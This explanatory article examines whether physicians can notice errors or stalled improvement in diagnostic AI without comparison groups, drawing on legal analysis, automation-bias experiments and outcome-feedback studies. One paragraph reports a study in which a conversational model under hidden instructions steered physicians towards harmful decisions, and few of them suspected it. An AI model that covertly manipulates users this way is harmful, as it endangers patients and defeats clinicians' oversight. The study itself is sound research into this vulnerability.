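# Whether physicians can detect errors or stalled improvement in a clinical machine-learning system without a comparison group

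## What would a physician need in order to notice that a diagnostic system is failing?

A diagnostic machine-learning system learns from many past cases to recognise disease in new ones, such as a tumour on a scan or diabetic damage in a photograph of the retina. Usually a physician sees the output and makes the decision, but in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the sale of IDx-DR, a program that gives a screening result for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

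In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) consider whether some patients should go without a diagnostic system, as a control group, after hospitals adopt it. Otherwise, they write, it is dangerous to rely on physicians to spot errors, and especially failures to improve, because "the human doctors may not have anything to compare to". A comparison group, in the wide sense, is any set of patients, readers or systems that the system under study has not influenced, so their results show what would have happened without it. Froomkin and Kerr were law professors and Pineau a computer scientist, and most of their article concerns malpractice law. They also published a chapter under the same title in *Robot Law: Volume II* (2025).

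### How the comparison might disappear

Froomkin and colleagues start by assuming that a machine-learning system will at some point become measurably better than human specialists at one diagnostic task. By "better" they mean that, to a statistically significant degree, the system raises fewer false alarms without missing more cases, misses fewer cases without raising more false alarms, or improves on both counts. They consider a back-office specialty such as radiology or pathology, where a treating physician would still be involved but would read the system's report instead of a colleague's. This was a forecast in 2019, and parts of it have since come closer to being true. The commentary site CAFE cites a Microsoft study in which an AI system solved 80% of 56 very hard published cases and physicians solved 20%, though these medical journal cases are very different from those of an ordinary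 clinic's patients.

Law and cost then favour relying on the machine. An American physician commits malpractice by causing injury through care that falls below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and Froomkin and colleagues expect courts to raise that standard to include using any system that is demonstrably better. They cite as precedent *The T.J. Hooper*, a shipping case in which a judge found it negligent to sail a tugboat in 1928 without a working radio for storm warnings, although carrying one was not yet a general custom. Once the standard includes using the machine, overruling it takes courage, because a physician who does so and turns out wrong has departed from the method with the better record. Insurers and hospitals also have a reason to rely on the machine alone, because adding a specialist costs more.

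The legal part of this argument is a prediction, and not everyone accepts it. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz argues that a duty to adopt or rely on such a system arises only where an institution has endorsed it and physicians understand it well enough to make an informed judgment. The economic part would still hold even if Berz is right.

The next step in the argument is a forecast about the labour market, and it is the largest leap. In this forecast, hospitals at first keep as many physicians as before to double-check diagnoses. They then save money by giving each remaining physician more cases, until the review is little more than a sanity check. Students see a shrinking field and choose another, training posts close, and after a generation few people can make the diagnosis unaided. The article's footnotes give mixed evidence on whether students are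 turning away. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of displacement put many students off radiology, but in the United States the 2017–2018 matching round brought the highest percentage of applicants to diagnostic radiology since 2010. CAFE reports an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of physicians use AI, but that figure doesn't show how many depend on it or how many could still make the diagnosis alone.

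Hospital databases pair diagnoses with outcomes. If unaided diagnosis disappears and one system makes all the diagnoses, the databases will gain no new records of patients diagnosed any other way.

Froomkin and colleagues consider a case in which a certain set of symptoms always yields the same wrong diagnosis and physicians always act on it. They conclude that if no data would emerge to suggest the right diagnosis, there is a problem, and neither the system nor an outside observer would necessarily detect it. The error would be even harder to detect if the system also chose the treatment. Unlike the forecasts, this inference can be tested now, on systems already in use and on the physicians who use them.

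Froomkin and colleagues doubt that anybody could be confident that a system retrained on its own results had not got worse, though they do not claim that it must. They think the larger risk is that it stops improving. They also admit that medicine without AI has much the same problem, since ethics rules out control groups of patients with deadly diseases, and oncologists can go for years without learning how the other treatment would have turned out. The difference, in their view, is that clinicians can criticise one another. Radiologists make different mistakes from one another, whereas hospitals running the same program may all make the same ones. Competing firms might bring back some variety if each had the whole database or a separate one of similar size and quality, but they expect firms to guard their data. They also doubt that control groups are the solution, on ethical and practical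 grounds, and propose that the law require a physician's meaningful participation in diagnosis.

In an early comment on the draft, the economics website Equitable Growth (2018) expressed less concern. It argued that doctors cannot be removed from the process, because a diagnosis assigns a patient to a category that humans defined, and doctors later assess whether the assignment was right. It expected problems to arise later, when systems start recommending treatments without being able to explain why. Someone does have to check the diagnosis, but that person needs evidence to check it against, and how soon the evidence arrives, and from whom, varies considerably by disease.

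### What counts as right, and how often

A reference standard is the best available way to establish whether a patient has a condition, such as a biopsy, a period of follow-up or a panel of experts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives two contrasting examples. The American College of Surgeons built a surgical risk calculator from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, and those records already showed whether each patient had died or suffered a complication. Researchers who trained a model to find diabetic eye disease in photographs had no such recorded outcome, so they validated the model against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

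This contrast matters for the 2019 argument because deaths are recorded whoever makes the diagnosis, whereas a panel of ophthalmologists can provide a reference standard only while there are ophthalmologists who can grade a retina unaided. Some fields use both kinds of standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a review of systems that read heart tracings, accepted cardiac imaging and angiography as reference standards, and also a clinician's own reading of the tracing. Experts also don't always agree. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), two physicians independently rated the same 1,387 cases for errors in history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment, and their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect.

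Given a reference standard, every patient falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented, for a system that screens 1,000 people for a cancer:

| | Has the cancer | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| System clears the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Overall, the system is right about 895 of 1,000 people, fewer than the 950 a program would get right by clearing everybody. Because overall accuracy depends heavily on how common the disease is, the STARD guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy asks researchers to print the whole table. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*,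 a review of programs that detect disease from children's breathing sounds, found that many of the tests were reported without enough figures to reconstruct one.

The 135 flagged patients go for further tests, and physicians discover the 95 false alarms fairly soon; in Froomkin and colleagues' example, surgeons operate and find no tumour. The ten patients with missed cancers go home along with 855 healthy ones (about one in 87), and nobody looks at them again until they fall ill. The results for flagged patients also don't show how many cancers the system missed. If there were 100 cancers instead of 50, the physician would still see 135 flags and 40 confirmed cancers, but sensitivity would be 40%.

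*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images and helped them detect cancers, but did not replace them. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Counting the missed cancers took a lot of work, because the researchers had to include those that surfaced between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Even then, it would have been hard to judge whether 80.5% was good without the control group's 73.8% for comparison.

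Many systems give a risk rather than a yes or no, and these can also be judged on calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will have the event. No single patient can reveal a calibration failure, because even when the 20% is correct, four in five such patients stay well. Calibration can also worsen while the system still ranks patients sensibly. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four deployed systems, one of which predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.01 before deployment, 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. Over the same three periods, the chance that it ranked a patient who had the event above one who did not went from 82% to 81% to 78%. A physician on that ward would still have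 seen the sicker patients near the top of the list, even though the percentages beside their names had become less accurate.

### Three failures and six comparisons

"Failing" covers at least three different things, and they call for different evidence.

To notice a single wrong answer, someone needs more information about that patient. If the system clears a woman who has cancer, the error might be revealed by a second reading, a biopsy, or a lump that appears eight months later. Complaints and incident reports mostly catch individual errors like this. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) judges that such signals are unlikely to be sufficient on their own for monitoring generative AI.

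A systematic error recurs in the same kind of patient or situation and does not average out. Froomkin and colleagues describe a project that used neural networks to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. The network rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had put such patients straight into intensive care, where they survived very well. Caregivers recognised the mistake because they knew these patients were not low-risk. If the mistake had involved a less familiar condition, physicians might have blamed bad luck each time a patient sent home did badly. In the invented screening programme above, a physician who sees 200 people a year would encounter about two of the missed cases, months apart, and would have to guess what they had in common.

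Stalled improvement means that a system's performance stays flat although a better method or better data would raise it. The figures in the table of 1,000 people need not change. Sensitivity might be 80% this year, as it was five years ago, when a sharper scanner, a new blood test or a more varied set of training cases available elsewhere would have raised it to 90%. The records of patients who would have done better under the improved method look like everyone else's, so a physician needs results from somewhere that uses that method to see the gap.

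What to compare the system with is a practical question for anyone who buys or uses one. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes "What is the comparator?" among seven questions to ask before trusting a tool, and lists "nothing at all" as one possible answer. Physicians have six main possible comparators. The table shows what each can reveal in principle, if someone collects the data well.

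| Comparison | A single wrong answer | A systematic error | Stalled improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician's own reading, made before seeing the output | Yes, if the physician is right | Yes, if somebody logs disagreements and groups them by type of patient | Only where human readers overtake the system |
| The patient's outcome | Yes, sometimes years late | Yes, with enough similar patients | No, if every patient had the same method |
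| Patients treated without the system | No, it compares groups | Yes, if results differ for one kind of patient | Yes, if care without the system does better |
| An earlier period | No | Only an error that has appeared or grown since then | A flat line, with no sign of whether better was possible |
| Another system | A disagreement, without showing which system is right | Yes, unless both share the error | Yes, if the other system does better on the same patients |
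| A case with a known answer | Yes, for that case only | Yes, for the kinds of case in the set | Only while the set holds cases that the system gets wrong |

Several of these entries are less reliable than they appear. Outcomes can mislead when a correct warning prompts treatment that prevents the predicted event, because the warning is then counted as false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows in simulations that a system can appear worse the more harm it helps to avert. Comparison with an earlier period, which Kopanitsa used, cannot reveal an error that was present from the start. Two AI systems may miss the same errors. In one evaluation cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, AI programs that graded a paediatric decision-support tool's answers agreed with one another more than with physicians.

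Patients treated without the system give a physician a way to separate its effect from other changes, which is hard to do otherwise. In the primary-care study, a rate tied to common mistakes fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the AI tool and stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Without the second group, nobody could have told whether the tool had lowered the rate or the patients had changed.

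The physician also has to see the comparison. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer, when they could change their own. The researchers therefore had an unaided answer to every question, but the physicians never learned whether any of the model's recommendations had been correct.

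## Can a physician recognise a wrong answer in a single case?

A physician judging an AI's answer for a single patient can compare it only with her own view of the case. The outcome may be months away, and often nobody else has read the scan. She can detect an error if she would have reached the right diagnosis alone and keeps to it when the machine disagrees. Many physicians give up their own diagnosis in that situation. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

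Researchers test whether physicians can recognise a wrong answer by using cases whose diagnosis is already known. They give physicians advice that is sometimes wrong, either because they planted an error or because they left in the system's own mistakes, and count how many cases the physicians still diagnose correctly.

### How many correct diagnoses survive

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports an experiment in which physicians answered questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer. The 46 physicians in dermatology made 736 decisions, and their average accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% after seeing the model's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 65%.

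That rate overstates how well the physicians caught errors. The published counts imply another 44 decisions in which the model was wrong and the physician had already been wrong alone, none of which ended in a correct answer. In some of these, the physician may still have distrusted the model and preferred a wrong answer of their own. In total, physicians faced a wrong answer from the model 92 times and finished with the right one 31 times, an accuracy of 34%, down from 52% when they answered alone. On the other 644 decisions, where the model was right, physicians had scored 73% alone. The questions the model got wrong were therefore harder for the physicians too, so their own judgement was less reliable when they needed it to catch an error.

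*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% consulted, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These averages include the three cases without errors, so if both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse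 off than no advice.

In a harsher test from October 2026, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*) asked 225 physicians to work through anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to guide them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Under the harmful instructions, most physicians made at least one harmful decision, most of those who did so reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two suspected that it was steering them. Diagnostic systems aren't ordinarily instructed to mislead their users, so this result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for daily practice.

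Experiments found the same weakness before language models were common. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine on eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected it both times and 42% never did. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI system. This label made no difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as poorer but relied on it anyway, so at least part of the apparent deference to machines may be deference to advice of any kind.

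In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 73.0% accurate on written cases without help, and 11.3 percentage points less accurate when a systematically biased model advised them. The largest fall in accuracy comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

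| Experiment | Physicians and task | Accuracy for comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | 46 physicians, dermatology questions | 52% alone, on the questions the model got wrong | 34% | 31 of 48 correct answers kept |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, six written cases | 84.9% with error-free AI | 73.3%, with errors in three of the six cases | – |
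| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians, eight chest X-rays | – | – | Both times by 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians, written cases | 73.0% alone | 61.7% | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 80–82% with correct suggestions | 20–46%, depending on experience | 20–46% |

Researchers need to know the right answers to fill in rows like these. To measure the harm from wrong advice, they also need diagnoses that the advice did not influence, ideally from physicians working alone. Physicians in practice have neither. A physician who gives up a correct diagnosis for the machine's wrong one ends up agreeing with the machine, just as when both are right.

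It's hard to say how well the percentages carry over to a clinic. Physicians there can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose an error they would miss on paper. But in the experiments with planted errors, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than they would have if they saw one wrong answer a month.

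### Errors that leave nothing to check

A false alarm gives the physician something to examine. If a system marks a harmless shadow on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the shadow and dismiss it. If the system misses a tumour, there is no mark, and the radiologist has to read the whole image unaided to find it. In the invented screening programme, somebody would have to recheck all 865 cleared patients, which is most of the work the hospital wanted to save.

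*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* makes a similar distinction within automation bias. It separates commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. The experiments in the table all gave physicians an answer to accept or reject, so they provide more evidence about commission errors. A wrong diagnosis has features of both, since it gives the physician something to check but also leaves out the right answer.

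Physicians may recognise omissions less often than other errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. There is a hint of the same pattern in Gaube's X-ray study, where whether the advice was good or bad made a large difference in two cases with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Unaided readers often miss disease in those places.

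Omissions also seem to account for much of the danger, at least in advice from language models. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that failures to recommend a critical test or treatment made up 76.6% of the severely harmful mistakes across the models evaluated. That figure describes the models' advice before any physician could notice the omissions.

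Clinicians can miss visible errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers in a paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that either staff assembled from a standard template or a language model drafted. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were evidently reading them. They removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the child's record, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

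A clinician who knows the child may well question an unsupported statement because it adds something to the record, but a wrong expansion is harder to notice because it replaces the right one and reads just as smoothly. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in this trial's 117 final records as seriously consequential. But the reviewers would have seemed busy and careful to a manager who counted their edits. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records, since the number of edits doesn't show what the reviewers overlooked.

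### What explanations repair

If a system gives reasons for its answer, a physician might be able to find the faulty step. The best evidence for this comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers neither added errors to the output nor removed the model's own.

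Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group. The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses only weakly support that conclusion. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. So the reasoning did little or nothing to make radiologists reject more wrong answers. Some of its benefit may have come from the model being right more often, in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. The reasoning still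 had an advantage in a regression that accounted for the model's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format.

Radiologists adopted wrong answers most often when they saw the ranked list. Even though it included alternatives, they adopted a wrong first entry in 63% of cases when the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% when it was not. The comparison between formats is rough, because the formats gave wrong answers on partly different cases and some radiologists would have made the same mistake alone, but the difference is large.

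Citations can also lead physicians to abandon a correct answer. In the dermatology experiment, physicians judged whether each source that the model cited supported its answer. When a physician's unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they found no citation that supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already found the model persuasive may have judged its sources more generously.

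Other studies found that explanations did little to protect against errors, or were harmful. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions, notes that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice in Jabbour's study. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain over no explanation. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased model answers markedly reduced the benefit physicians got from AI, and that step-by-step reasoning could not make up for the loss.

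An explanation is a poor check when the system builds it around the answer it has already given. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless mole that the AI classified as melanoma. A language model justified the classification by pointing to irregularities of shape, colour and border. These are real warning signs, but an unusual harmless mole can partly show them too. In the paper's experiment with 623 members of the public, wrong predictions with explanations like this cut accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for wrong predictions with only a confidence score. A person has to know what an unusual but harmless mole looks like to resist such an explanation.

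### Whether experience, training or warnings help

In most of these studies, experience helps physicians recognise wrong answers, but seldom enough to make them reliable. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among those with moderate experience, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. A radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared participants' answers before and after AI feedback and found much smaller losses from incorrect feedback. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points for all participants and 9.6 for students. Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection from clinical experience, but their physicians faced active persuasion from the model.

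Xu's team obtained the most encouraging result. They asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in 12 photographs, with AI predictions that were wrong for two or three of them. Unlike the lay participants, experienced physicians who saw a language model's explanations benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. But without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. The result shows that they did not follow the AI blindly, but it is weaker evidence that a physician who has the right answer will keep it.

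The physicians who gain most from AI are often the least able to check it. In the study of rare blood diseases, a language model's suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but did not improve those of specialists. Xu similarly observes in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people AI could help most are often the most likely to be misled. If specialists dwindle once machines make most diagnoses, as Froomkin and colleagues forecast, the remaining physicians would get a lot of help from the system and have less knowledge with which to contradict it.

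Physicians sometimes sense that the AI's advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. In some of them, participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, or felt less confident after receiving wrong ones. The physicians in Gaube's study were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. A hospital could perhaps use that doubt, for example by asking for a second reading whenever a physician accepts the AI's answer with low confidence. But physicians' confidence does not always fall when the AI is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They felt somewhat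 more confident with the AI switched on, and their confidence did not track its accuracy.

General training in AI has not prevented these errors. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of it, including practice in critically evaluating a model's output, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice did more harm when participants saw it before making their own diagnosis, which is one argument for having physicians make theirs first.

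Warnings about the particular case look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

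The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects. But only the traffic light could single out a bad recommendation, because a benchmark average is the same for every patient. The light's colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families. The physicians therefore no longer had to rely on their own judgement alone, and how much the warning protected them depended on whether the three models could detect ChatGPT's errors.

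## Can physicians learn from their patients' outcomes that a system is wrong?

A physician who accepts a wrong answer from the system may find out later, when the patient fails to recover or returns with the disease that the system ruled out. One such case could be bad luck, but the outcomes of dozens of patients should show whether the system is trustworthy, provided that the physician hears about them and interprets them correctly. Physicians can misinterpret outcomes even when they hear about every patient.

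### Sixty patients with immediate feedback

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from two online experiments with physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. The physicians were told that an AI agent had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new treatment, meaning the patient was more or less likely to improve with it. Half the patients had each label. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were false, because the treatment had the same effect in both groups.

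In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered, against 20% of untreated ones. In the second, with 118 physicians, the treatment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each label from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it, which *When Success Is Not Enough* describes as a common measure in research on how people judge causes. The correct rating was therefore 50 for both labels in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

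| | Experiment 1, "high" label | Experiment 1, "low" label | Experiment 2, "high" label | Experiment 2, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Treated and untreated, out of 30 | 27 and 3 | 17 and 13 | 23 and 7 | 11 and 19 |
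| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and after 60 outcomes they still rated the treatment about 20 points higher for patients with the "high" label. In the second experiment they also rated a useless treatment as substantially effective, which may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the scale. Since 70% of patients recovered untreated, no treatment could have added more than 30 points, but some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered. That would have produced ratings of about 70 for both labels, so it can't explain the gap between them.

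In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, which is above neutral. Neither physicians' answers nor their general attitudes to AI were significantly related to how often they gave the treatment, so there was no sign that sceptics did better.

### How the physicians' choices shaped their evidence

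The physicians in the first experiment followed the labels, so they left only about three of the 30 patients labeled "high" untreated, a very small group for learning how such patients do without treatment. If chance decided each recovery, about half of physicians with three untreated patients would see none of them recover. To them, the treatment would seem to add 70 points instead of 50. The others would see at least one recover and get too low an estimate, so chance variation in small groups can't explain an average rating of 69.5.

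The physicians' choices also made the totals misleading. On average, about 65% of patients labeled "high" recovered, compared with about 48% of those labeled "low", because physicians had given more of the "high" group a treatment that worked. A physician who simply tallied recoveries by label would have thought the AI was right, even though her own decisions had caused the gap.

To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients under one label with treated patients under the other. About 19 of 27 recovered under one label and 12 of 17 under the other, or 70% in both groups. Most physicians seem not to have used this comparison, though it was available to them.

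In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered under each label, so even the simple tally contradicted the AI, but the gap in the ratings was as large as before. The number of recoveries did differ, with about 16 treated patients recovering under the "high" label and about 8 under the "low" one. Physicians who remembered the number of treated patients who recovered, rather than the share, would have concluded that the treatment worked and that the labels were right.

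The correlations fit this explanation. Physicians who treated more of the patients labelled "low" also rated the treatment as more effective for them, with a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. The cause might run the other way, since someone who comes to believe in a treatment will use it more. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014) reports a similar link in an earlier experiment. People used a fictitious, ineffective medicine more when they thought it had no side effects, and the more they used it, the more likely they were to believe it worked. An AI's recommendation may likewise lead physicians to use a treatment often, see many patients recover after it, and attribute those recoveries to the treatment.

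A fair comparison group and a clear account of it may not be enough for physicians to learn that a system is wrong. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* tested something close to this, though not with physicians. Participants who were told that chance had decided which patients received a drug rated its effect at 54.5 on average, compared with 52.5 among those who were not told. Although 88% of participants correctly attributed untreated patients' recovery to the illness clearing up by itself, they did not subtract this recovery when judging the drug's effect.

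Physicians in the first experiment of Vinas and colleagues could have checked the labels without harming anyone. If they had treated all 60 patients, about 42 would have recovered, compared with about 34 under the choices they made. They could then have compared the outcomes of the 30 treated patients under each label. But without untreated patients, they could not have tested whether the treatment worked at all.

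These results may not apply directly to a hospital. The researchers recruited through a survey platform and relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors. The disease was fictitious, so the physicians had no knowledge of it to set against the labels, and they saw no medical history and could order no tests. The task concerned response to treatment, not diagnosis. No group saw the patients without labels, or with labels from a human source, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect was due to AI. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among anonymous internet users when the labels were not presented as an AI's.

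Following the labels may also have been reasonable. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, medicine trains physicians to work within established classifications, and participants probably assumed that somebody had validated this one. The patients they saw also gave them weaker evidence than the true recovery rates suggest. If chance decided each recovery, about a third of physicians in the first experiment would have seen a difference of 14 points or more between treated patients with the two labels. A physician with a good reason to trust the AI could therefore have kept some of that trust after 60 patients. This argument is much less convincing for the second experiment's ratings, because the treatment did nothing and each physician could compare, on average, about 34 treated patients with 26 untreated ones.

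### What physicians hear about their patients

Physicians in practice get much less information than this. An outcome may take months or years to appear, and by then another doctor may be looking after the patient. In a German survey of emergency medical staff, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 47.2% of respondents often or very often wondered what the final diagnosis had been after taking someone to hospital, and 95.4% said they would use an official way to find out. People who care about feedback may have been more likely to respond, but the result suggests that indifference isn't the main reason staff don't learn outcomes.

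Patients who get worse may also go somewhere else. *Revisit rates and associated costs after an emergency department encounter* (Duseja, Bardach and colleagues, 2015) found that 8.2% of adults who had visited an emergency department in six American states returned to emergency care within three days, and that 32% of those return visits were to a different institution. Some returns are planned, and some happen because the patient didn't follow advice. But when the first physician did make a mistake, they would often have no routine way to learn of it.

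Researchers can find such cases by linking records. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *ER doctors commonly miss more strokes among women* (2014) describes a study that linked emergency and inpatient records for 187,188 patients at 1,016 hospitals. Up to 12.7% of people admitted with a stroke had potentially been misdiagnosed earlier in an emergency department. A physician who sent one of them home with a headache would have needed the admitting hospital's records to learn of the stroke.

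Physicians also mostly test the patients whom a system flags, which leaves a gap in what they can learn from outcomes. Estimates of a test's accuracy are distorted when only selected patients undergo the reference standard, a problem statisticians call verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks, notes that researchers have long studied this problem in diagnostic medicine and cites work by Begg and Greenes from 1983.

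In the invented screening programme of 1,000 people, the system flagged 40 of the 50 people with cancer and cleared the other 10, along with 855 healthy people. Suppose that physicians test everyone flagged, plus 50 cleared patients with worrying symptoms, and find 5 cancers among those 50. They now know of 45 cancers, 40 of which the system flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 89% when it is really 80%. One in ten of the cleared patients they tested had cancer, compared with about one in 87 of all cleared patients, so the system's all-clear looks less trustworthy than it is.

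This happens in published evaluations as well as in clinics. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of thyroid studies, found that laboratory confirmation was generally available only for nodules that surgeons had removed. The calculation therefore left out nodules that doctors only monitored, which were probably benign more often. *Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification* reports that few patients in its low-risk category turned out to have cancer. However, it notes that tissue samples came mainly from patients referred for further investigation, and that some low-risk patients had no long-term follow-up.

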